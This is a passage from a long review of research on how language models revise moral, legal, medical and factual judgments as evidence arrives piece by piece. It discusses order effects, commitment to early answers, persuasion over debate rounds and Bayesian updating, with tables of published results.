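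The models also had few verdicts to commit to, because the researchers deleted their own questions and the models stated an explicit verdict in at most 11% of their conversational replies. For most combinations of model and style, the rate was close to zero. Whether a model sticks to a verdict that it has stated and can still see is a separate question.

### Five decisions, each graver than the last

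Other experiments track a model's choices as the stakes rise. For *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write five-step dilemmas from a list of everyday moral norms, including one that begins with a wallet full of cash. They checked the dilemmas by hand and kept 3,302.

1. You find the wallet and need money. Do you return it?
2. A stranger demands it and promises to return it. Do you hand it over?
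3. You find someone who says the cash was for a child's medical treatment, but the name on the ID doesn't match. Do you believe them?
4. The person threatens to hurt you. Do you give in?
5. A police officer orders you to hand over the wallet. Do you obey?

Wu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. From the second step on, each model saw the earlier steps and its own choices. Three models had labelled each option with the value it best represented, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value when an option representing it was available.

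The models mostly kept favouring the same values but changed how strongly they favoured them. The table shows some of the published scores converted to percentages.

| Value | Model | Chosen at step 1 | Chosen at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.6% | 68.2% |
| Liberty | GPT-4o | 26.8% | 33.6% |
| Loyalty | GLM-4-Air | 26.8% | 18.6% |
| Sanctity | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.0% | 41.7% |

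Care was the steadiest value. Every model chose it between 63% and 74% of the time at every step.

These shifts don't measure how models revise a verdict, because each step asks about a new decision. A later threat does not change whether it was right to return the wallet. The last step is also always meant to have the highest stakes, so a change between steps 1 and 5 could come from the stakes, the position in the sequence or the model's earlier choices. The options change as well. On average, models chose fairness over loyalty 83% of the time but split almost evenly between fairness and care, so they could choose fairness more often at later steps just because it is paired with loyalty more often there.

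Comparing the same two values at both steps removes that last problem. Llama 3 70B chose authority over liberty 62% of the time at step 1 and 33% at step 5. But the change could be a sensible response to the situations, since obeying a police officer under pressure differs from following a rule at a dinner party.

Wu and colleagues varied the context by showing models each step alone, all five steps at once, or the steps in sequence with the model's earlier choices. They describe models as applying one principle rigidly when they saw everything at once, tending to favour care when they saw isolated steps, and adapting more while staying coherent when they went through the sequence. This is the right kind of comparison because a difference between the verdicts on step 5 alone and on step 5 after the other four cannot come from the severity of step 5 itself. It still wouldn't separate the influence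 of the earlier events from that of the model's earlier choices.

The stories also follow a fixed path, whatever the model chooses. In the wallet dilemma, step 3 begins with the decision to look for the owner yourself, even if the model has just chosen to give the wallet to the stranger. The model's input can then include a record of one choice and a story that assumes the other. If the model chooses differently at the next step, it may be adjusting to the plot.

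Wu and colleagues conclude that the models imitate patterns in their training text instead of following stable principles. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time and sanctity over fairness 57% of the time, but care over fairness only 52% of the time. This is weak evidence of inconsistency. Care still comes out slightly ahead of fairness, and each comparison draws on different dilemmas, so a person with stable principles could produce the same percentages.

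*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) measures how often a model reaches a given verdict at each level of severity, and whether that rate moves steadily, stays flat or swings back and forth by more than chance. In a scenario about a chemical spill, every model intervened more often as the situation worsened, except those that already intervened almost every time. In another, about how much data a financial company should disclose, most models' choices hardly depended on how much data was requested. A Claude Sonnet model chose full transparency at every level, while 85% to 90% of the time Kimi K2.6 followed an instruction to hold back.

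Both of these models scored well because the measure gives high scores to decisive, orderly patterns, whichever verdict the model favours. Swings between verdicts are the main sign of a problem, since there is rarely a good reason to intervene at a low level of danger, hold back at a medium one and intervene again at a high one. A steady rise in intervention is a normal response to severity. To find an order effect as well, an experimenter would have to present the same levels in different sequences and compare the verdicts at each level.

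### Ten rounds of argument

Models can also change their verdicts when a conversation adds arguments but no new instalments of the story. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two positions, had them discuss the question for ten rounds with a model that held the opposite view, and then asked them to choose again. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether to let street artists perform when they have a permit to gather but are still waiting for permits for loud sound and projections.

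The table shows how often models changed their choice. In the debate, each side argued for its position as it liked. In the persuasion condition shown here, the other model tried to change the tested model's position by offering facts and research. The last column shows how far models moved, on average, from their first position when they rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

| Model | Changed choice after debate | Changed choice after persuasion | Movement after debate |
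|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 29.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 18.0 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 13.4 points |

These figures combine moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, in equal numbers. Claude often refused the safety requests, which helps explain why it changed its choice so much less than GPT-5 did. Its resistance could have been weaker on the moral dilemmas alone.

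Geng and colleagues probably increased the shifts by picking questions on which the models disagreed, since verdicts on such questions may be unstable even without a debate. Random variation in the ratings can also exaggerate movement. If a model's rating varies at random around 55, a first answer of 65 will tend to be followed by a lower one, which counts as movement away from its first position. Asking each question twice with no discussion in between would show how much of the change is random. Random variation is unlikely to account for all of GPT-5's shift, because the share of choices it changed also depended on the type of persuasion, from 60.8% after appeals to values to 72.7% after appeals to information.

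Geng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet after different numbers of rounds. The models' stated choices changed early in the discussion and then levelled off, but their actions, such as what they would decide as the city official in charge, kept changing. An experimenter who asked only which position a model preferred could wrongly conclude that it had settled.

GPT-5 changed its choice in over half of the debates, even though its role was to argue for its own view, so a first verdict probably doesn't generally keep a model from revising it. But the facts of the case stayed the same, so this result, like Wang and Koch's, provides little evidence about how models respond to a late fact. GPT-5 may also have revised too readily in some debates because its opponent was persistent.

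## Experiments on whether an early verdict affects the final one

To test directly for early commitment, researchers can give a model the same evidence in separate conversations and ask for a verdict halfway through in only some of them. If the evidence against a defendant comes first, an early guilt rating will probably be high, and a model that stays close to it will give a higher final rating than one asked only at the end. If the evidence for the defence comes first, the early rating will probably be low, and staying close to it will keep the final rating down. In both cases the first half of the evidence gains influence, so commitment should produce a primacy effect or at least weaken a recency effect.

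### Six criminal cases, rated once or twice

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). They used six real criminal cases from Polish courts, simplified and translated into English. Each case opens with the charges, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part in either order. The models rated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and had to reply with only a number.

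In about half of the trials, the model rated the defendant once, after reading the whole case. In the rest, it rated the defendant after the first part, then read the second part with that rating still in the conversation and rated the defendant again. Each model completed 720 trials with the standard instructions, or about 30 for every combination of case, order and number of ratings. Every trial was a new conversation.

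The cases and the design came from *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), a study of 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people without legal training. The table gives the average final rating for people and models. A positive difference is a recency effect.

| Who judged | Ratings given | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
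|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

The last part of the case counted for more in every row, and this recency effect was larger after an early rating. It grew by 0.57 points for GPT-4o, 0.37 for GPT-5.2 and 0.93 for people, whereas commitment to the early rating would have shrunk it. The increase was statistically significant for all three, and a combined analysis found no reliable difference between them in its size.

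These averages are a little rough because each trial used a randomly chosen case, so some rows contain more trials on cases that look bad for the defendant. The significance tests adjust for this, and working back from them suggests that the recency effect actually grew by about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for GPT-5.2. On those figures, GPT-5.2 showed almost no order effect when it gave only one rating. That would fit Tennant and colleagues' finding that conversations about dilemmas showed recency between messages but not within one.

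The bigger limitation is that there were only six cases. Repeating each case dozens of times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it cannot show how the effect would vary across other cases. Ratings differed far more between the six cases than between the two orders. When Bessis and colleagues turned down the setting that controls randomness, the averages barely changed, so randomness in the answers does not explain the effects.

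### The same effect in lawyers

Wojciechowski and colleagues call the human result an evaluation bias. People judge new information more extremely if they have judged, rather than only read, earlier information that points the other way. Earlier experiments had found the same effect with advertisements, where people rated an appealing one more highly if they had just rated an unappealing one. In the criminal cases, judges, prosecutors and attorneys all showed both the order effect and the evaluation bias, and there was no evidence that either was weaker in them than in people without legal training.

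Probability theory gives no reason for a belief to change just because somebody asks about it. A juror who is 65% sure that the defendant is guilty should still be 65% sure after saying so. Research on people has produced conflicting results about the direction of any change. Wojciechowski and colleagues review two experiments that seem to show people becoming committed to an early view. In Carlson and Russo's experiment, people who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted later evidence in its favour. In Yearsley and Pothos's, people who gave more intermediate judgments became less likely to abandon their initial belief about a suspect.

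People tend to resolve conflicting evidence by fitting it into a coherent account. Engel, Glöckner and Timme point out in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that this tendency could favour early evidence, if the first interpretation influences how people read what comes later, or late evidence, if the last item determines how they read the rest.

### Why GPT-4o's guilt ratings rose

An early rating also raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating in both orders, by 0.70 when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. The average rise was about 1 point, and the stronger recency effect added 0.3 to it when the incriminating part came last and subtracted 0.3 when the exonerating part did. GPT-5.2's ratings rose by only about 0.15 on average, and people's fell by less than 0.1.

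Bessis and colleagues call the rise a measurement bias and suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its earlier output. Anchoring could explain the rise when the incriminating part came first, because the early rating was presumably high. It is a poor explanation when the exonerating part came first, because GPT-4o then gave its early rating after reading only the charges and that part. Anchoring on that rating should have lowered the final one, unless the early rating was already above 4.77, the average when the model read everything and answered once. The published analysis covers only the final ratings, so it does not rule out that possibility.

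Another possibility is that judging the case in steps made GPT-4o give more weight to incriminating evidence than to exonerating evidence, regardless of order. Zeng and Zhang (2026) found a similar imbalance in medical judgments. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then gave it signs that the patient's breathing had become much better or much worse. Worse breathing raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of the gap remained after they allowed for how far each estimate could rise or fall. If GPT-4o treated incriminating evidence the way Qwen3-8B treated signs of worse breathing, its guilt ratings would rise in both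 orders. This is a guess, because GPT-4o is a different model and a doctor has reasons to be cautious that a juror does not.

Answering an earlier question might also change the final answer even if that question had nothing to do with guilt. Bessis and colleagues propose a control in which the model answers a neutral question halfway through. If the guilt ratings still rose, the interruption, rather than the early verdict, would be responsible.

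### Three prompts that did not remove the effects

Bessis and colleagues also tried to reduce these biases by changing the general instructions. They told the model to act as an impartial legal expert in one version, to take its time and reason carefully in another, and to be ready to justify its rating with details of the case in a third. Each model completed 720 trials with each version. The table shows how much the recency effect changed compared with the standard instructions, averaged over trials with one and two ratings. Under the standard instructions, the effect was about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2.

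| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act as a legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Be ready to justify the rating | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its recency effect by about a fifth, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify itself nearly doubled its recency effect. An early rating raised GPT-4o's final ratings in every version, and the expert and justification prompts made that rise larger in GPT-5.2.

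This was a narrow test of what prompts can do. The models could reply only with a number, so they could not write down their reasoning even when told to reason carefully. Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that ask for written reasoning, because the model might then reach intermediate verdicts, making it harder to compare one rating with two. They also did not tell the models that the order of the evidence was random. In the human experiments that Schwarz reviews, telling participants this removed most of the recency effect.

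In Zeng and Zhang's experiments, two prompts aimed directly at the problem also failed to make the model's revisions reliable. One told the model to consider the evidence first, and the other warned it against anchoring on the earlier estimate.

### Guilt is not the same as blame

A guilt rating in these experiments is an estimate of whether the defendant did it, and it can differ completely from a moral verdict. In the story of the burning houses, it is certain from the first instalment that the man broke in. Learning about the fires removes the blame without making the break-in any less certain. A model could resist revising one of these judgments while readily revising the other.

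The biases of trained judges also seem to depend on the question. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compares 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other people. All three groups overestimated the damage from intentional harm relative to accidental harm. But the judges and attorneys were less biased than the others when choosing punishments for accidental harm, and gruesome descriptions influenced them less. Wojciechowski and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that expertise reduced order effects in judgments of guilt.

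In one respect, guilt is the better subject for an experiment, because it is a question of fact and Bayes' rule applies to it directly. Moral verdicts also depend on facts, such as whether the cashier took the money. If the order of the evidence affects a model's estimate of such a fact, it probably affects the model's verdict on the person too. It is much less clear that the result carries over to cases where everyone agrees on the facts and the hard part is weighing them.

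### When the question comes

Bessis and colleagues found that models and people shifted the same way when they had to answer early. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths compared asking for a judgment while the evidence was still arriving with asking only at the end. They found instead that timing affected many models and people in opposite ways, and that the biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

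The belief-adjustment model predicts that people who answer as they go will favour late evidence when the material is simple. If people in this study did so, a language model with the opposite bias would favour early evidence when asked along the way, as one would expect if it stuck to its earlier answers. Neither GPT model favoured early evidence in the criminal cases. The two studies also conflict on the trend, since GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order than GPT-4o. Two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend, but the conflict is a good reason not to assume that an early question always strengthens a model's preference for late evidence.

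A model can favour early information without giving any early verdict. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) places one informative item among nine neutral ones, in first, fourth, seventh or tenth position, and asks for the model's belief only at the end. In two versions of a model called Ibis0 and in both modes of Qwen3, the item moved the final belief further when it came first. The models had given no earlier answer, so commitment to one cannot explain this primacy effect. The neutral items also did not conflict with the informative one, whereas the two halves of the Polish cases always conflicted with each other. An experimenter who finds primacy in a conversation with early verdicts therefore needs to run it without them as well, to test whether the verdicts contribute to the effect.

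### Showing or hiding the first answer

In the criminal cases, asking for an early rating added a verdict to the conversation, but it also added a question and a break between the two halves of the evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the model's answer by hiding it and keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

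Their questions were factual. In the main experiment, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then saw the question again, followed by either its first answer or "xx" in its place. Next came advice from a fictional second model, whose answer and accuracy the researchers could set. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was hidden. The prompt also gave the second model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. Finally, the first model answered again.

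Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it.

The researchers also measured the model's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave to the options, and compared its final confidence with what Bayes' rule would require. Suppose the model starts out 75% confident, or at odds of 3 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall to 3 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.3, or 56% confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to 27%, and it would switch answers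 when it should have kept its first one. It reacted to agreement by nearly the right amount.

Gemma 3 12B deferred even to an adviser that was no better than chance. When its first answer was hidden, it usually switched to the adviser's answer unless it had started out more than 77% confident.

The next table covers only the trials in which the adviser disagreed. The last two columns show how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian figure, with confidence measured from 0 to 1. A negative number means the model lowered its confidence too much.

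| Model | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured | Not measured |

For the two Gemma models, seeing the first answer made final confidence more accurate on average, because their tendency to keep that answer roughly cancelled their overreaction to disagreement. So a model that changes its mind less often when it can see its earlier answer is not necessarily revising too little. GPT-4o revised too much whether or not it could see its answer. But when the models received no advice, seeing the answer raised the confidence of all three by more than Bayes' rule justifies, since they had learned nothing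 new.

Some follow-up experiments with Gemma 3 12B narrow down the cause:

- **Copying.** The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one, so it was not just repeating whatever it saw.
- **Facts in the prompt.** The researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see it (17.2% against 33.2%). This matters for moral scenarios, where the facts of the case are also in the prompt.
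- **Another model's answer.** The prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. The difference disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The last result suggests that the model kept the answer because it was its own. Wang and Koch found a similar preference when they attributed moral positions to GPT-4o, but only a slight one in the newer GPT-5.4. All the models Kumaran and colleagues tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the bias could be weaker in current ones. Not every model they tested showed it. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, so it evidently could not use the advice at all.

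The studies also measured different things. Bessis and colleagues used the models' stated ratings, while Kumaran and colleagues derived confidence from the probabilities behind the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that the confidence a model reports mostly reflects how committed it is to an answer. A stated rating could therefore change after an early verdict even if the model's underlying estimate did not.

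### Planting a different first estimate

Changing an earlier answer, instead of hiding it, shows how much it affects the next one. In their medical experiment, Zeng and Zhang told Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate of a patient's risk was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, while keeping the current medical evidence the same. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points on average, so about a third of the difference carried over. For a second outcome, whether the patient would need drugs to support blood pressure, the new estimate rose by 24 points.

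Carry-over from the earlier estimate made mistakes worse, though some would be reasonable if the model took that estimate as a summary of how the patient had been doing. When the planted estimate was extreme and pointed away from what later happened to the patient, the model's average error was 59 points, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way.

The model's real earlier estimates also made it somewhat less accurate. When Qwen3-8B saw its previous estimate, it was less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30% than when it judged the current evidence alone. Seven other open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters also became less accurate on average, and the larger ones did not consistently do better. These models are far less capable than the strongest of late 2026, and the task was hard for them. Even without its earlier estimates, Qwen3-8B was only slightly better than chance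 at predicting which patients would need a ventilator.

An experimenter could plant a moral verdict in the same way. The experimenter would give a model the first three instalments about the burglar and a blame rating of either 2 or 9, presented as the model's own earlier answer, then reveal the fires and ask for a new rating. The two conversations would otherwise be identical, so if the final rating depended on the planted one, that would be direct evidence that early verdicts affect later ones.

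### Why a first answer persists in one design and not in another

GPT-4o was tested on both the criminal cases and the latitude questions, and its results on the latter suggest one reason why the designs disagree. When no advice followed, showing GPT-4o its first answer cut the rate of changes from 35.2% to 0.7%. When the adviser disagreed, showing the answer cut the rate only from 87.9% to 83.8%, so it did little to stop GPT-4o from changing an answer that had been challenged. In the criminal cases, the second half of the evidence always challenged the first, so a model that behaves this way would show little persistence there.

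That does not account for o1-preview or the Gemma models, which often kept a visible answer despite disagreement. The type of challenge may matter for them. The adviser gave only an opinion, on a question the model had already answered using all the information it had. In a criminal case, the early rating was based on half the evidence, and the second part added new facts. A model has better grounds for keeping its answer when an adviser disagrees than when new evidence arrives.

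The comparison conditions also differ. Kumaran and colleagues compared a visible answer with a hidden one in otherwise identical conversations. Bessis and colleagues compared an interrupted case with an uninterrupted one, and the interruption could create recency by itself, because it presents the second half of the evidence separately, just before the final question. If so, the growth in recency could hide some commitment to the early rating. For example, if the interruption added 0.6 points to GPT-5.2's recency effect and commitment subtracted 0.23, the net increase would be the 0.37 points in the raw averages. The experiment rules out commitment strong enough to outweigh the effect of the interruption, but not weaker commitment.

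Combining the designs would separate these effects. Some models would read the whole case without a break, some would answer a neutral question halfway through, and some would rate guilt halfway through. The early rating would be either visible or hidden when models gave their final one. Comparing final ratings between the visible and hidden conditions would isolate the effect of commitment, and comparing them between the neutral-question and no-break conditions would isolate the effect of the interruption.

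The form of the first verdict could matter too. It was a single number in the criminal cases and a single letter in the latitude questions, but a chatbot asked about a quarrel usually writes several paragraphs of reasons, which stay in the conversation along with the verdict. Those reasons might make the model stick to its first view more than a number would, much as a premature answer can mislead a model later in a task. Or they might make revision easier, because a model that has written "he had no reason to be in the house" has stated the assumption that the fire will disprove.

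## Tests of belief revision where the right answer is known

Tasks with a known answer provide an objective measure of how much a model should have revised its answer, which moral scenarios lack. If a user has stated every requirement for a program and the program still fails its tests, the model has not revised it enough, and nobody has to decide what a reasonable reader would think. Such a failure can also come from a lack of skill, so a good experiment includes a comparison in which the model gets all the information at once.

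### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, made this comparison on 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and school maths. They split each task's instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model could ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer.

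The 15 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, they scored 39% lower than when they received the original instructions in one message. When one message listed all the pieces as bullet points, they kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Each conversation was run ten times, and the same model could solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. A model's score in its better runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled.

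In the programming and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when a model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Lack of information cannot fully explain this gap, because a model that answered early could try again after each new message. But this is only a correlation, and the problems that models answer early may differ from the others.

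Better evidence comes from a follow-up with GPT-4o, in which the user repeated some or all of the instructions.

| How GPT-4o received the instructions | Average score on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 |
| List of pieces, one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with each message repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 76.6 |

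In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, yet the score is 14 points lower than when the same list opens a fresh conversation. The repetition led to a correct answer in about 43% of the conversations that would otherwise have failed. Based on the published averages, starting fresh would have produced a correct answer in at least 78% of those cases. Something in the earlier exchanges was therefore still lowering the score, and the model's own attempts are a likely cause. Correct programs were 27% longer on average when the instructions had come in pieces, which suggests that models built on their earlier attempts instead of discarding the parts that no longer belonged.

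The models also gave too much weight to the latest message. In one task, the user supplied new documents in each of eight messages, and the model updated a summary every time. In the final summaries, 20% of the citations were to documents from the eighth message, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. Documents from the first message were also cited more often than those from the middle messages. This pattern would not show up in an experiment with only two considerations, or two halves of a criminal case, because there is no middle.

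Newer models have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They argue that the underlying fault is the model misreading the user's next message, not answering early, since users often want a provisional answer. The simulated user adds a detail without objecting to the wrong answer, and the model takes this as acceptance.

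To test their explanation, they had another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the original model answered. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%. However, the rewriting also removed the model's earlier answers, and one of its rules was to ignore the assistant's replies, so the improvement is just as consistent with early commitment.

Either problem could arise in a moral conversation. A user might read that the man did wrong and reply only that "both houses were on fire." The user has not said that the verdict was mistaken, and a model might treat the fires as one more detail about a burglary.

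### Diagnosing before the evidence is in

A medical diagnosis can be a single choice from a list, which makes it closer to a moral verdict than a program is. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MINT, a test that presents 1,035 cases in instalments. In one version, the model sees the question and the possible diagnoses first and is told to wait until it has enough information. It can answer at any point and change its answer later. In the other version, the question comes only with the last instalment.

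The 11 models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini, small open models and models trained for medicine. They gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses for some of the models on the largest group of cases. The first two columns cover only the cases the model answered.

| Model | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Answer, question last | Everything in one message |
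|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| o4-mini | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 53.3 |

Fang and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first answer and the answer when the question comes last, which reached 62.6 percentage points for one model in another group of cases. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because the model has seen only part of the case when it first answers. Comparing the second and third columns is a fairer test of commitment, since the model has seen the whole case in both. For GPT-5-mini they are almost the same, so answering early did no lasting damage. Med42-v2-70B, an older medical model, scored about 11 points lower when asked early, and the small Qwen model scored 20 points lower.

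GPT-5-mini went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases, and from right to wrong in 1.7%. It corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers. Qwen2.5-3B went from right to wrong more often (16.0%) than from wrong to right (9.6%).

It is unclear how much the instruction to wait helped, because every model received it whenever the question came first. Some clearly did not follow it. Med42-v2-70B chose a diagnosis from the question alone, before reading about the patient, in 99.9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.7%. The drawback was that Claude never gave an answer in 22% of the cases in the table when the question came first. Withholding the question worked more reliably than instructing the models to wait.

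Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer. In cases with ten instalments, GPT-5-mini answered straight after the results 75% of the time when they came second, 14% when they came fifth and 8% when they came last. These percentages appear to come from only 36 cases, and part of the drop occurs because the model had often answered before the later results appeared. Still, the 75% figure is some evidence that one striking finding can make a model answer before it has seen the remaining instalments. In a moral scenario, an early instalment that reveals a death or a betrayal might have the same effect.

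Early answers did more lasting harm to models in Laban and Hayashi's tasks than to the strongest models in MINT. One possible reason is that a diagnosis, like a bare moral verdict, can be replaced by changing a single word, whereas a program built on a wrong assumption needs rewriting in many places. Another is that MINT invited the model to reconsider after every instalment.

### How far a belief should move

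A right or wrong answer shows whether a model revised enough to change its choice, but not whether its confidence moved by the right amount. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures this from the probabilities that models give to the next words. In one example, the question is whether someone's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that this person prefers reading social observers.

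They first compared the probability the model gave to a fan of Austen making that statement with the probability it gave to a fan of Shakespeare making it. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two is the factor by which the odds should change. They then measured how much the odds did change when the statement came before the question. The standard is therefore based on the model's own probabilities, much as Qiao and Lagnado's was based on each participant's own ratings.

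Every model changed its odds too little in response to evidence. Among the smallest and largest models in each of five families, the slope of actual against expected changes on a logarithmic scale ranged from about 0.30 to 0.48, where a perfect slope would be 1. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 2.7. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule. The correlation between actual and expected changes rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

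The slope is low partly because the models' changes were scattered around the expected ones, not only because they were too small. For that Qwen model, the correlation between actual and expected changes was 0.74, so the slope would have been 0.74 even if its changes had been the right size overall. Its actual slope was 0.48, so its changes were also only about two-thirds as spread out as they should have been. Imran and colleagues do not know why, although the slope was lower for evidence whose wording was improbable under the models. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters and were not trained as chat assistants, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

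Chat models can err in the other direction. *BayesBench*, the source of the Reddit verdicts polled after each instalment, also has a coin task in which Samanta and colleagues showed the same seven models from 2024 up to 100 flips and asked them to predict the next one. The coin's bias is unknown and every value is equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives a simple formula:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

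After 2 heads in 8 flips, the correct estimate of the chance of heads is 30%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the coin was biased.

The wording of the question may explain some of this overshooting. If a coin lands heads 25% of the time, the best prediction for any single flip is tails. A model trained to give correct answers could therefore put nearly all its probability on "tails" while representing the coin's bias accurately. Similarly, a model that gives blame a probability of 100% may have picked that answer without being certain of it.

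In both studies, the experimenter can calculate the strength of the evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used messier evidence from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. In one trial, Ann Griffiths accused George Gowens of robbing her. Her testimony that he tore a banknote from her hand is strong evidence, while her claim that she was not drunk is much weaker. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, received the evidence in three rounds and chose to convict or acquit after each. The evidence most favourable to conviction came either first or last.

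The models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, and conviction rates then fell sharply as weaker evidence arrived. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove this order effect. Cheng and colleagues interpret the effect as a primacy bias, but the fall in conviction rates alone doesn't establish one. Rates should have fallen if the later evidence pointed towards innocence. If it pointed weakly towards guilt, they should have risen slightly, and a fall would suggest that the models were averaging the evidence instead of adding it up. The averaging version of the belief-adjustment model predicts such a fall.

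Only the last round can distinguish primacy from averaging, because only then have both versions supplied the same evidence. Primacy predicts more convictions in that round when the strong evidence comes first, while averaging predicts fewer. Differences in earlier rounds may reflect the different evidence supplied so far. When instructed to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after a first round of strong evidence and 22% after a first round of weak evidence, but any careful juror would also treat those two rounds differently.

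### When one fact overturns a conclusion

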